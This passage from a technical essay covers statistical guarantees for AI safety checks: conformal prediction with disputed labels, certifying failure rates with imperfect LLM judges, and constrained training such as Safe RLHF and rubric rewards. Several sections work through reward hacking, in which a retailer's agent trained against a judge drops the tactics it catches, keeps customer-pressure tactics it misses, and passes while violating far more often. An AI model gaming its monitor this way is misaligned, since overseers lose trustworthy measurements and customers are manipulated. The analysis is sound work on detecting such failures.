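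A reference answer, a formula or a test function can settle whether each of these cases is a violation. In other settings, a violation either happened or didn't, but no record can show which. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, study decisions about whom to treat, including whom to offer an AI-powered intervention meant to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. They count a person as harmed if the outcome is worse than it would have been without the treatment, much like the definition of harm in guaranteed safe AI. But the data only include each person's outcome with the treatment or without it, never both. Someone who did well after treatment was not harmed by it, but someone who did badly might have done badly anyway. Jin and Egami therefore calibrate on observable stand-ins for harm. For randomised experiments, they prove that the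 chance that a new person is both treated and harmed stays below α, even though no case of harm can be confirmed.

### When experts disagree about the label

Jin and Egami can use stand-ins because the stand-ins replace a fact that is definite but hidden. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens when experts disagree and more opinions would probably not settle the matter.

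Their main example is diagnosing skin conditions from photographs. The system uses conformal prediction, as the shield for the taxiing robot did, to give a set of possible conditions for each patient. Conformal prediction is a special case of conformal risk control in which the loss is 1 if the set leaves out the correct answer. Here, though, the researchers had only dermatologists' opinions about which answer was correct.

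Several dermatologists had examined each of 1,949 cases and ranked the conditions they considered plausible, out of 419. Stutz and colleagues turned the rankings into weights that added up to one for each case, with a dermatologist's second choice counting half as much as the first, and so on. The usual procedure keeps only the condition with the most weight and treats it as the true label. When they calibrated prediction sets on these voted labels for 72% coverage, the sets contained the voted condition about as often as intended, but coverage measured against all the experts' weights fell short by 10 percentage points on average. One set omitted melanoma, a skin cancer, although experts had listed it as a possibility.

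The shortfall arises because voting discards the experts' disagreement. If the experts' weights are 60% eczema and 40% psoriasis, the voted label is eczema, so a set containing only eczema counts as correct even though it leaves out 40% of expert opinion.

To remedy this, Stutz and colleagues draw labels at random in proportion to the weights and calibrate on the drawn labels. For this patient, a draw gives eczema with probability 60% and psoriasis with probability 40%. With one draw per patient, the usual proof applies, and the sets contain a label drawn this way with probability at least 1 − α. With a single draw, the result depends heavily on luck, so they prefer several, such as ten. But ten copies of one patient are not exchangeable with a single new patient, so the proof guarantees only 1 − 2α, which is 44% for a coverage target of 72%. In the experiments, average coverage still matched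 the target. A variant that sets aside extra calibration data guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ can be very small.

In *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) recovered the full 1 − α guarantee with several labels per case by replacing ranks with e-values, which are never negative and have an expected value of at most 1. The probability that an e-value reaches 1/α is at most α. The average of several e-values is still an e-value even if they depend on one another, so the guarantee holds when the data contain copies of the same patient.

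Including minority opinions made the diagnoses less specific, increasing the average set from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. The equivalent for the retailer's agent would be passing more drafts to staff.

### When disagreement is only error

Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, treat the majority vote as the truth and each annotator's label as a noisy measurement of it. About 50 people had labelled each of 10,000 small photographs of things such as animals and vehicles. Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on one person's label per image, which differed from the majority label in about 5% of cases, and aimed for prediction sets that contained the majority label 90% of the time. The sets contained it about 93% of the time, because random labelling mistakes make the model look less reliable than it is, which leads the method to produce larger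 sets.

Labelling errors that all go in the same direction can instead lower coverage. In a simulation with ten classes, coverage fell below 90% when Einbinder and colleagues relabelled examples of the rarest classes as the most common one. They note that such errors can happen in medicine, where annotators may label a rare abnormality as normal. Coverage could also fall when errors pushed numerical labels toward the average or always upward. For any kind of label error, there is some way of scoring the cases that lowers coverage.

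The retailer should worry about raters missing pressure, because it is rare and easy to overlook. If raters miss 30% of it at random, a cut-off that lets through 19 labelled violations in 1,000 drafts actually lets through about 27, a true rate of 2.7%. Random errors in both directions would probably make the agent far too cautious. If raters wrongly marked 5% of acceptable drafts as pressure, the agent would have to hold back about 60% of all its drafts to meet the 2% target, even with a perfect judge. Correcting for these mistakes requires measuring how often raters make them, which requires trusted labels for comparison.

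Einbinder and colleagues' approach makes sense for the photographs, since a blurry animal is either a cat or a dog. Stutz and colleagues' approach makes more sense when competent people would still disagree after a careful second look. We can't tell from the labels which situation applies, because a 60–40 split could mean that 40% of the raters made a mistake or that the case is borderline.

### The raters become part of the rule

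Suppose one draft in ten is a second truthful reminder about the midnight discount, 40% of potential raters would call it pressure, and nobody objects to the other drafts. The retailer still has to decide how to turn opinions into labels. The table shows the effect of four choices, leaving out the small correction for sample size:

| A draft counts as pressure if | Chance that a second reminder counts | Violation rate if the agent sends everything | Second reminders it may send at a 2% target |
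|---|---|---|---|
| one randomly chosen rater objects | 40% | 4.0% | 50% |
| most of three raters object | 35% | 3.5% | 57% |
| most of 101 raters object | 2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| any of three raters objects | 78% | 7.8% | 26% |

The conformal guarantee is valid in every row. The agent may send half of the reminders with a panel of 101, but only about a quarter under a rule that any objection counts. The choice of raters matters as much as the voting rule. The in-house experts in the DICES study were much stricter than the crowd, so a chatbot calibrated on their labels would have to decline far more often than one calibrated on the crowd's.

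The retailer actually enforces a limit on sending drafts that this group of raters, voting in this way, would call pressure. On average, at most 2% of drafts may go out and be of this kind. To know what the 2% meant, a regulator would have to ask who the raters were and how the retailer counted their votes.

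## Certifying a failure rate with an imperfect automated judge

A conformal cut-off determines which messages an agent may send. Before releasing an updated agent, the retailer may want to know how often it applies pressure with no filter on its messages. People can label a few hundred messages, and a language-model judge can label tens of thousands. But if the judge flags 5% of acceptable messages, the measured rate of pressure will be 5% even for an agent that never applies any.

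*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labelled set to measure the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). It then uses a large judge-labelled set to test whether the failure rate is below a limit α, correcting for the judge's errors.

### The corrected threshold

Let R be the true failure rate and J the share of answers that the judge flags. The judge flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of the acceptable answers, so

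J = TPR × R + FPR × (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R.

If TPR is greater than FPR, J rises with R. The failure rate is therefore below α exactly when J is below

α′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α.

Solving the same equation for R gives an estimate of the failure rate, (J − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating prevalence with an imperfect test.

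Since J, TPR and FPR all come from samples, the test leaves a margin. At 5% significance, it certifies the model only if the observed J is below

α′ − 1.645 × √(V₁ + V₂ + V₃),

where

- V₁ = α′(1 − α′)/n_J is the sampling error in the judge's flag rate, for n_J judge-labelled answers;
- V₂ = α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ comes from estimating the TPR on n₁ human-labelled failures;
- V₃ = (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ comes from estimating the FPR on n₀ human-labelled acceptable answers.

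Collecting more judge verdicts reduces only V₁. The factors α² and (1 − α)² are the squared shares of failures and acceptable answers when the failure rate is at the limit, so V₃ usually dominates when the limit is low.

If a judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, then for α = 10%, α′ is 5% + 0.85 × 10% = 13.5%. That is easy to distinguish from the 5% of answers the judge would flag for a perfect model. Suppose the model actually fails 5% of the time, people label 500 answers and the judge labels 10,000. The margin is about 1.9 percentage points, so the model passes if the judge flags fewer than 11.6% of answers. On average the judge will flag 9.25%, and the model will pass about 98% of the time.

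The judge doesn't help much here, though, because a test that used only the 500 human labels would pass this model more than 99% of the time. Feng and colleagues derived a condition for when the judge improves on the human labels alone. With these error rates and a 10% limit, the condition is met only if the true failure rate is above about 8%. The judge is more useful at higher rates, and with a limit of 25% and a true rate of 20%, it raises the chance of passing from about 85% to 97%.

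### Tests on toxic comments and chatbot replies

Feng and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets, with 1,000 random trials for each setting. On Jigsaw (online comments) and Hate Speech Offensive (tweets), they tested small language models that classified each text, and counted a wrong classification as a failure. On SafeRLHF, they tested the chatbot Alpaca-7B and counted an unsafe reply as a failure. The judges were open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

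The test kept false certifications to about 5%. When the judge was accurate, the test also certified good models more often than a test using only human labels. In a simulation with a true positive rate of 95%, this advantage disappeared once the judge's false positive rate reached 50%.

A version of the test that was given the judge's exact error rates did better than every practical method. Feng and colleagues call the difference the oracle gap. When the rates are known, V₂ and V₃ are zero, and the test can detect any difference between J and α′ with enough judge verdicts. Some uncertainty remains if the rates are estimated, however many verdicts the judge gives.

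In one trial on the tweets, this uncertainty led the test to certify a classifier that was wrong on 41% of tweets, well above the 30% limit. People had labelled only 25 tweets, and in that sample the judge happened to flag 53% of the correct classifications, which raised α′ to 67%. The judge flagged 45% of the larger set, which was below α′, so the classifier passed. A 5% test allows some errors of this kind, and the proof adds an error term that shrinks only as the samples grow.

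An alternative called prediction-powered inference usually certified good models more often than the corrected test. It starts from the failure rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it according to whether the judge flags a larger share of answers in the large set than in the human-labelled one. It doesn't estimate the judge's true and false positive rates. Feng and colleagues prefer having these rates because they help a developer choose a judge.

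### Why rare failures are out of reach

For α = 0.1%, the same judge gives α′ = 5.085%. The test must now distinguish 5.085% from the 5% that the judge would flag for a perfect model. Uncertainty about the FPR alone must therefore be small enough that

1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95/n₀) ≤ 0.00085,

which requires about 180,000 human-labelled acceptable answers. Even then, a perfect model would have only an even chance of passing. A model that failed 0.05% of the time would need four times as many labels for the same chance.

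The table compares this with an exact test that uses no judge and certifies a model if people find no failures at all.

| Limit α | Corrected threshold α′ | Acceptable answers people must label to give a perfect model an even chance, counting only FPR uncertainty | Human labels needed without a judge, if none is a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13.5% | about 15 | 29 |
| 1% | 5.85% | about 1,700 | 299 |
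| 0.1% | 5.085% | about 180,000 | 2,995 |

At 0.1%, using the judge this way requires 60 times as many human labels as ignoring it. The judge's false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.1% before the two approaches needed similar numbers of labels.

Prediction-powered inference avoids this penalty because it can give the judge less weight, but then the judge contributes little. With unlimited verdicts from this judge, the best weighting would save more than half of the human labels needed to estimate a failure rate of 10%, but only about 1.5% of those needed to estimate a rate of 0.1%.

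Better statistics can narrow the oracle gap somewhat. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keep the error rates within ranges suggested by the human labels. This reduces random variation but introduces some bias if the ranges are wrong. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also let the judge's error rates vary with its confidence. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, but they are tiny compared with a 60-fold difference.

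In practice, the correction can produce failure rates below zero. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For films, only three human-labelled items were outside the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with an estimated false positive rate of 3.2% and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the judge flagged a smaller share than that.

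A judge that misses most failures causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in a live system for agents that handle transactions. If a judge with that TPR flagged 10% of cases, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its FPR. If it flagged none, its verdicts would set no upper limit on the failure rate.

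So a noisy judge can help certify moderate failure rates, but very few low ones. A developer who wants to show that an agent gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 conversations needs thousands of careful human labels or a far more accurate judge.

### Chance constraints with a safety classifier

Certification describes a model's average behaviour. The same error rates can also help a system decide whether to give a particular answer. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, designed such a system for constraints that no program can evaluate with certainty, such as "the reply must not be harmful". They write each one as a *chance constraint*,

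P(violation | the classifier's verdict) ≤ r,

where the user chooses r. The system picks the best action that satisfies this condition, or a safe default if none does.

A classifier's score is not a reliable probability, so the system checks the classifier against held-back labelled examples. These show how often it passes harmful and harmless replies. Bayes' rule then turns those frequencies into the probability of harm after a pass. With the TPR of 0.90 and FPR of 0.05 from before, and 10% of replies harmful, that probability is

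(0.10 × 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

A reply that the judge passes would meet a 2% limit on the chance of harm. If 20% of all replies were harmful, that chance would be 2.6%, and the same reply would exceed the limit. The guarantee therefore depends on the overall percentage of harmful replies, which the user has to supply.

The held-back examples also guide the classifier's training, so it can score better on them than on new cases. Kim and colleagues compensate with *conservative testing*. For each example, they check whether a small change in the classifier's output, up to a distance ξ, would flip its verdict, and if so they assume the less favourable verdict. Suppose this gives a pass rate of 7% to 13% for harmful replies and 93% to 97% for harmless ones. The upper bound on the probability of harm uses 13% in the numerator and the lowest rates, 7% and 93%, in the denominator,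 which raises the figure from 1.2% to about 1.5%.

They proved that this gives a valid bound if the labelled examples are close enough to real inputs, the classifier's output changes smoothly with its input, and ξ is large enough. The right size for ξ depends on how sensitive the classifier is and how well the examples cover the inputs. In the language experiment, they set ξ to 200,000 divided by the number of examples.

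In that experiment, the language model OPT-1.3B wrote 16 candidate replies to each prompt, and a smaller model judged whether each was harmless. If no candidate qualified, the system apologised and declined to answer. Violations stayed below every chosen limit, and the system was up to three times safer than earlier methods at a similar level of helpfulness. However, the "harmless" labels came from another trained model, not from people, so the results show that the system met its limits as that model measured them.

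Low limits require a lot of data here too. In a simulated robot task, the system achieved collision rates below 0.01% using ten million examples, which a simulator could label easily. Kim and colleagues give a general bound on the data needed to keep both kinds of classification error below α. The bound is proportional to α^(−d), where d is the number of input dimensions, so with ten dimensions, halving α multiplies it by 1,024. The bound may far exceed the data actually needed, but it offers little reassurance for text, which has many more dimensions.

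### Judges that abstain or escalate

A judge is usually more accurate on some cases than on others, so a developer can choose to accept its verdicts only when it seems confident. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to judges that decide which of two answers people would prefer. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and a small labelled set determines how confident the judge must be.

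The procedure starts with the strictest confidence threshold. It counts how often the judge's accepted verdicts disagree with the human labels and calculates an upper confidence bound on the disagreement rate. It then relaxes the threshold step by step and stops before the bound exceeds 10%. With 90% confidence in the calibration, accepted verdicts will agree with people at least 90% of the time.

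This requires a reliable way to measure the judge's confidence, since language models tend to overestimate how often people will agree with them. Jung and colleagues give the judge examples of several annotators' past choices and ask it to imitate each one. If the imitations disagree, confidence is low. A cheap model judges first, and uncertain cases go to stronger models in turn. If the strongest is also uncertain, the system abstains.

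The system met a 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials on summaries of online posts, using 500 calibration examples. GPT-4 never met the target when it judged every case, but the system gave a verdict on only 55.7% of cases. On chatbot conversations with an 80% target, the system gave a verdict on 79.1% of cases, and cheaper models handled most of those. It also tended to abstain on comparisons that people found subjective, which makes it useful for finding borderline cases.

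Very high targets again require many labels. To guarantee 99.9% agreement with the same confidence, the calibration set would need about 2,300 accepted verdicts with no disagreements, which would rarely happen when people disagree with one another.

Several 2026 papers propose ways to accept more verdicts at the same error rate. In *Selective Conformal Optimized Pairwise LLM Judging*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) show the judge each pair of answers in both orders and average the results, because judges often favour whichever answer comes first. If the data are exchangeable, their method limits the average error rate among accepted verdicts. At a 10% target, the observed rate was 9.7% to 9.9%. But they removed ties, so the test left out pairs in which people had no clear preference.

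Others combine several judgments. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (Cheng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of models, each with its own confidence threshold, and can send a pair of responses to people when the panel has no majority. On 1,800 human-labelled pairs, the method accepted more verdicts than the other methods with a valid guarantee. Like the retailer's 2% target, the guarantee limits errors as a share of all cases, not only the accepted ones.

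*Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has the judge produce a shortlist that probably contains the answer people prefer, then choose a single answer from it only if a second test certifies the choice. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) evaluates uncertain cases a second way before abstaining, but leaves subjective questions to future work.

### When two groups of raters disagree

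All these guarantees treat some set of labels, usually human ones, as the truth. Jung and colleagues use the annotators' majority vote. Feng and colleagues assume that every answer has a definite correct label and warn that "statistical validity should not be conflated with objective moral correctness". They leave human disagreement about the labels to future work.

The corrected test can give opposite results depending on who provides the labels. Suppose the judge flags 12% of the agent's messages, and the retailer asks two groups to label the same sample. The second group is stricter and counts many mild reminders as pressure. The judge misses most of those reminders, so its TPR is lower when measured against this group's labels. Its FPR is also lower, because the group agrees with more of its flags. The table ignores sampling error.

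| Labels from | TPR | FPR | α′ for a 10% limit | Estimated failure rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient group | 90% | 5% | 13.5% | 8.2% | pass |
| Strict group | 60% | 2% | 7.8% | 17.2% | fail |
| Both, pooled equally | 70% | 3.6% | 10.2% | 12.7% | fail |

The correction works in every row, recovering the rate at which each group would object. The judge's verdicts do not help determine which group is right. The pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen rater from the combined panel would object to a randomly chosen message. More judge verdicts would make all three estimates more precise but would not bring them closer together.

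A judge's error rate can also differ between kinds of case. In the recommendation study, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of items from the film catalogue and 21.8% of Amazon items, so a correction based on one catalogue could give misleading results on the other.

### When the model was trained against the judge

Training can also change a judge's error rates, as it did with the Road Runner agent. Suppose that 20 out of every 100 messages from the retailer's old agent apply pressure, and the judge catches 18 of them. Its TPR is therefore 90%, and its FPR is 5%. The retailer then trains the agent to avoid the judge's flags while still rewarding it for sales. The new agent drops most of the tactics that the judge catches and uses the ones it misses more often. Out of every 100 messages, 1 now applies pressure that the judge catches and 12 apply pressure that it misses.

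If the FPR is still 5%, the judge flags 1% + 0.05 × 87% = 5.35% of the new agent's messages. With the old error rates, the corrected estimate is

(5.35% − 5%)/0.85 ≈ 0.4%.

The true rate is 13%, but the agent would easily pass a test with a 10% limit. Labelling more examples with the same judge would only make the wrong result look more certain.

The formula fails because the judge's TPR on the new agent's messages is only 1/13, or about 8%. The retailer can discover this by having people label a fresh sample of those messages, which makes the correction valid again. But α′ is then 5.27%, barely above the 5% of messages that the judge would flag from a perfect agent, so the judge's verdicts are almost useless for the test. The human labels would reveal the problem on their own, since people would label about 13 in every 100 messages "pressure".

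## Training with a violation score: exact costs, learned costs and rubrics

Despite this risk, developers often train agents against imperfect judges because training can make an agent write fewer bad messages, whereas a filter can only stop them. The agent then learns partly from the violation score, which can come from a program, a model trained on people's labels, or a language model that works through a list of criteria.

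### A price on violations

The standard framework is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which adds a cost function and a limit to an ordinary MDP. The agent should

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R(π) is the expected total reward under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost and d is the limit. If the cost is 1 for each violation and 0 otherwise, J_C is the expected number of violations per run.

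Most training algorithms turn the limit into a price. They maximise the *Lagrangian*

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

and adjust λ as they go. If the latest batch of behaviour exceeded the limit, the algorithm raises λ, and if the batch stayed below it, the algorithm lowers λ.

Suppose each message that applies pressure earns the retailer an extra £10 on average, and the limit is 2% of messages. The penalty λ starts at zero, so the agent learns to apply pressure. When the rate passes 2%, λ rises. Once λ exceeds £10, the penalty outweighs the gain and the agent learns to stop. When the rate drops below 2%, λ falls, and once it is below £10 the agent starts applying pressure again. If all goes well, the rate settles close to 2%. An agent that gains from violations will therefore commit as many as the limit allows.

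Training this way requires much less of the violation signal than a shield or a proof does. The algorithm needs a cost only for behaviour that the agent actually tries, so nobody has to label states it never reaches or write down how the world works. But λ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent commits violations while it learns, which is harmless in a simulator but not with real customers. Even after training, the limit applies to an average, so it doesn't block individual violations.

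Simulators can supply exact costs. In Safety Gym, a set of tasks that OpenAI released in 2019, simulated robots have to reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. The simulator tracks the position of every object, so it can assign a cost to each step on which the robot touches something forbidden. The original experiments allowed 25 such steps in a run of 1,000, and a developer can check exactly whether a trained robot stays within that limit.

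### Safe RLHF

No simulator can compute whether a chatbot's reply is harmful, so *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses a learned cost. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is then trained to score well on the reward model.

Safe RLHF's main change was to ask raters separate questions about helpfulness and safety. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so a rater who must give one overall preference has to decide how to weigh the two. Raters agreed with one another 61.7% of the time when asked a single question, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when asked separately.

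Raters also marked each reply as safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The cost model learned from both kinds of label. One part of its training pushed the score of the more harmful reply in a pair above the other's. A second part pushed the scores of unsafe replies above zero and those of safe replies below it, so that zero marked the boundary.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to score below zero, but reinforcement learning offers no practical way to ensure that, so they limited the average score. The average doesn't measure how often replies violate the constraint. If nine replies score −2 and one scores +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one reply in ten is very harmful. They could make the limit stricter by adjusting a constant.

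They trained Alpaca-7B, a chatbot that is very weak by current standards, for three rounds. In each round, people labelled the current chatbot's replies, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models on those labels, then used the models to train the chatbot. From the second round, they also attacked the chatbot and added the prompts that still produced harmful replies to the training prompts. On a separate set of evaluation prompts, the share of replies that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final version more helpful than the original. The researchers tried seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as an adjustable weight, λ.

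The cost model's safe-or-unsafe labels matched the raters' 95.6% of the time in the first round, but only 84.5% and 85.9% in the next two. Training against it still reduced harm, as judged by people. The repeated labelling probably helped, since a kind of reply that one round's cost model misclassified could appear in the next round's training data with a correct label. Training for just as long against the first cost model might have produced a different result.

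The price of harm also depends on the learned judge. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to images, gives the update as

ln λ_new = ln λ_old + α × λ_old × J_C,

where α sets the speed and J_C is a moving average of the cost model's output, measured relative to the limit. If the chatbot finds harmful replies that the cost model scores as safe, J_C goes negative and λ falls, just when it ought to rise.

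### Guarantees about a learned cost

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished chatbot will meet its limit on new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test. Their method splits the prompts into two sets and trains a candidate on the first, using a stricter limit than the real one so that the candidate is likely to pass. The candidate then answers the second set. The cost model scores the answers, and the method computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost:

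mean score + t × s/√m.

Here s is the standard deviation of the m scores, and t depends on the chosen confidence level. If the bound is within the limit, the method returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep the old model.

For example, with 4,000 test prompts, a standard deviation of 2 and 90% confidence, the margin is about 0.04. If the limit is zero, a candidate with a mean of −0.05 passes, but one with a mean of −0.03 fails even though that mean is below the limit.

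Chittepu and colleagues proved that their method returns a model whose expected cost exceeds the limit with probability at most δ, which the developer chooses. The proof assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve and that future prompts resemble the test prompts. Expected cost is the expected output of the cost model, so if the cost model gives some kind of harmful reply a low score, that reply counts as safe under the guarantee. Adding test prompts tightens the bound but does not correct the cost model's error.

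In 30 trials with δ set to 10%, the method never returned a model that broke the limit. A method that failed 10% of the time would have only a 4% chance of doing this. The team also tried five limits of increasing strictness, with one run each. The new method met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Both experiments used the learned cost model to measure whether a model met the limit. As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts for harmlessness. It rated the new method's reply better in 46 cases, the older method's better in 29, and the rest as ties.

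*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the average cost with a comparison between the chatbot's whole distribution of costs and that of a reference policy. It trains the chatbot toward *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that the chatbot should exceed any given cost level no more often than the reference does. Nine very safe replies could then no longer make up for one that scores +10, unless the reference produced such replies at least as often. Another successor, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), balances reward against cost while the model writes, without changing its weights. Both methods still use the learned cost model.

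The way raters' votes become costs can matter more in training than in a filter. Suppose again that 40% of raters would consider a second truthful reminder of the midnight deadline to be pressure. If the cost model learns from individual votes, each second reminder has a cost of 0.4, and a 2% limit allows one in at most 5% of messages. If it learns from the majority votes of a large panel, the cost is 0. A filter built on those majority votes would only let through the reminders that the agent already writes, but training on them would teach the agent to add a second reminder wherever it increases sales.

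### When a judge's errors cancel out

A judge that is wrong 15% of the time can still be good enough to train against, provided its errors do not depend on what the agent does. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the mathematics for rewards of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In this setting, a "positive" is a pass, so the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad answers that it passes. If a share p of the answers is good, the expected reward is

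TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

If the judge's TPR is greater than its FPR, the expected reward rises whenever the share of good answers rises. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, increasing the share of good answers from 50% to 60% raises the expected reward from 0.60 to 0.66. With a perfect judge, the reward would rise by 0.10 instead of 0.06, so the noise weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it.

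Rad and colleagues studied GRPO, a common training algorithm. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation σ, then makes answers with positive results more likely and the others less likely. On average, the result for a good answer is higher than for a bad one by (TPR − FPR)/σ, where TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate. If TPR − FPR is positive, bad answers die out. If it is zero, training drifts, and if it is negative, bad answers take over.

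Rad and colleagues tested this by training a small model to write Python programs, using test results deliberately flipped at fixed rates. Accuracy rose when the checker passed correct programs more often than incorrect ones (a positive TPR − FPR), even when the difference was 0.3, and fell when the difference was negative. At 0.3, the model reached 16.0% accuracy with a checker that failed 70% of correct programs, and 14.6% with one that passed 70% of incorrect programs. They conclude that false passes are often worse than false fails, but their formula suggests that this depends on the stage of training. When a model is right 10% of the time, the first checker gives correct programs an advantage over incorrect ones that is 2.6 times as large, because almost all programs fail and a pass stands out. Late in training, by their formula, the second checker should work better.

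Random errors cause more trouble when there is a limit to meet. Suppose the retailer's judge catches 90% of messages that apply pressure and wrongly flags 5% of the others. An agent that never applied pressure would still have 5% of its messages flagged, which exceeds a 2% limit. λ would keep rising, and the agent might learn to say almost nothing. As long as the judge's error rates stay the same, the retailer can use the same correction as in certification and set the limit on flagged messages at 5% + 0.85 × 2% = 6.7%.

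### When training finds the errors

Consider two policies for the retailer's agent, again with a 2% limit on the judge's score:

| | Messages with pressure | Share of those that the judge catches | Acceptable messages wrongly flagged | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 2% | 100% | 1% | 3% |
| Policy B | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Policy A meets the real limit but fails the measured one, while policy B passes the measured limit despite exceeding the real one tenfold, so training selects B. If the agent starts near A, λ rises because the measured violation rate is too high, and the larger penalty pushes the agent toward B, where the measured rate is lower. The judge would have performed excellently in a test on A's messages.

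Training has to be able to reach B, but B can start out very rare. Suppose half of a model's answers are good and the judge passes 90% of those. It always passes one kind of bad answer, which makes up 1% of the bad answers, and fails the rest. Its TPR is 0.90 and its FPR is 0.01, so by the formula it is a very good judge. Now suppose each round of training keeps the answers that pass and copies their proportions into the next round. After one round, about 99% of the answers are good. But because the flawed kind always passes and good answers pass only 90% of the time, the ratio of flawed to good answers grows by a factor of 1/0.9 every round. Flawed answers outnumber good ones after 44 rounds and make up about 98% of the total after 80, while the pass rate keeps rising.

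Rad and colleagues' theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that all bad answers have the same chance of passing. Their experiments also kept the error rates fixed, and they leave judges whose errors change during training to future work. The Atari agent that found the corner where its classifier failed shows that this case can arise with a real learned judge.

### Proof checkers and test suites

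Exact checkers, where they exist, avoid the problem. A model trained against a proof checker can earn reward only with valid proofs, although it may prove something trivial if the formal statement doesn't match the intended theorem. For problems with a known final answer, a program can compare the model's answer with the known one. Researchers call training with such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that this method is useful only where a verifiable right answer exists.

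Test suites fall between proof checkers and learned judges. Each test gives an exact result, but the suite covers only some of the possible inputs. Suppose a program must decide whether a refund needs a manager's approval, and the tests try £100 and £600. A program that wrongly sets the threshold at £550 passes both. It will pass every time, so training could exploit this gap in the tests, unlike the random flips in the experiments above.

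*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied natural errors of this kind and found that training did not increase the overall share of false passes in any of the three families it tested. In one, the share fell. This fits the theory's prediction for a weak test suite that still separates right from wrong on average. A likely reason is that test suites seldom fail correct programs, so a buggy program gets no more reward than a correct one. However, close to half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to real bugs, which the overall rate does not show. These bugs were concentrated on particular tasks that a static analysis could have predicted.

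### Rubrics scored by language models

Usually no program can check medical advice or scientific explanations. Since 2025, researchers have extended the approach to such tasks with *rubrics*, lists of criteria that a language model checks one at a time. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model uses a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, labeling each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Another model then trains on the resulting scores.

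*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical formula. Each criterion k has a weight w_k, which is negative for undesirable properties, and the judge sets g_k to 1 if the criterion applies to the answer and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = [Σ w_k g_k over the positive weights + Σ |w_k| (1 − g_k) over the negative weights] / Σ |w_k|.

Suppose the retailer's rubric gives 5 points for answering the question, 3 for stating the refund terms correctly and 2 for not pressuring the customer. A reply that answers the question and states the terms correctly but pressures the customer gets 8 out of 10. A reply that answers without pressure but gets the terms wrong gets 7, so training rewards the reply with pressure more. The rule against pressure is just one criterion among several, with a weight that somebody fixed in advance. Raising its weight to 4 reverses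 the order, but adding more criteria could reverse it again. A retailer that wants to limit pressure would do better to take that criterion out of the rubric and give it its own cost and λ.

Splitting a judgment into criteria makes the reward easier to inspect and probably reduces errors like the judge misreading a question. But the judge still has to decide whether a criterion such as "pressures the customer" applies, and training still pushes the model toward outputs that the judge scores well.

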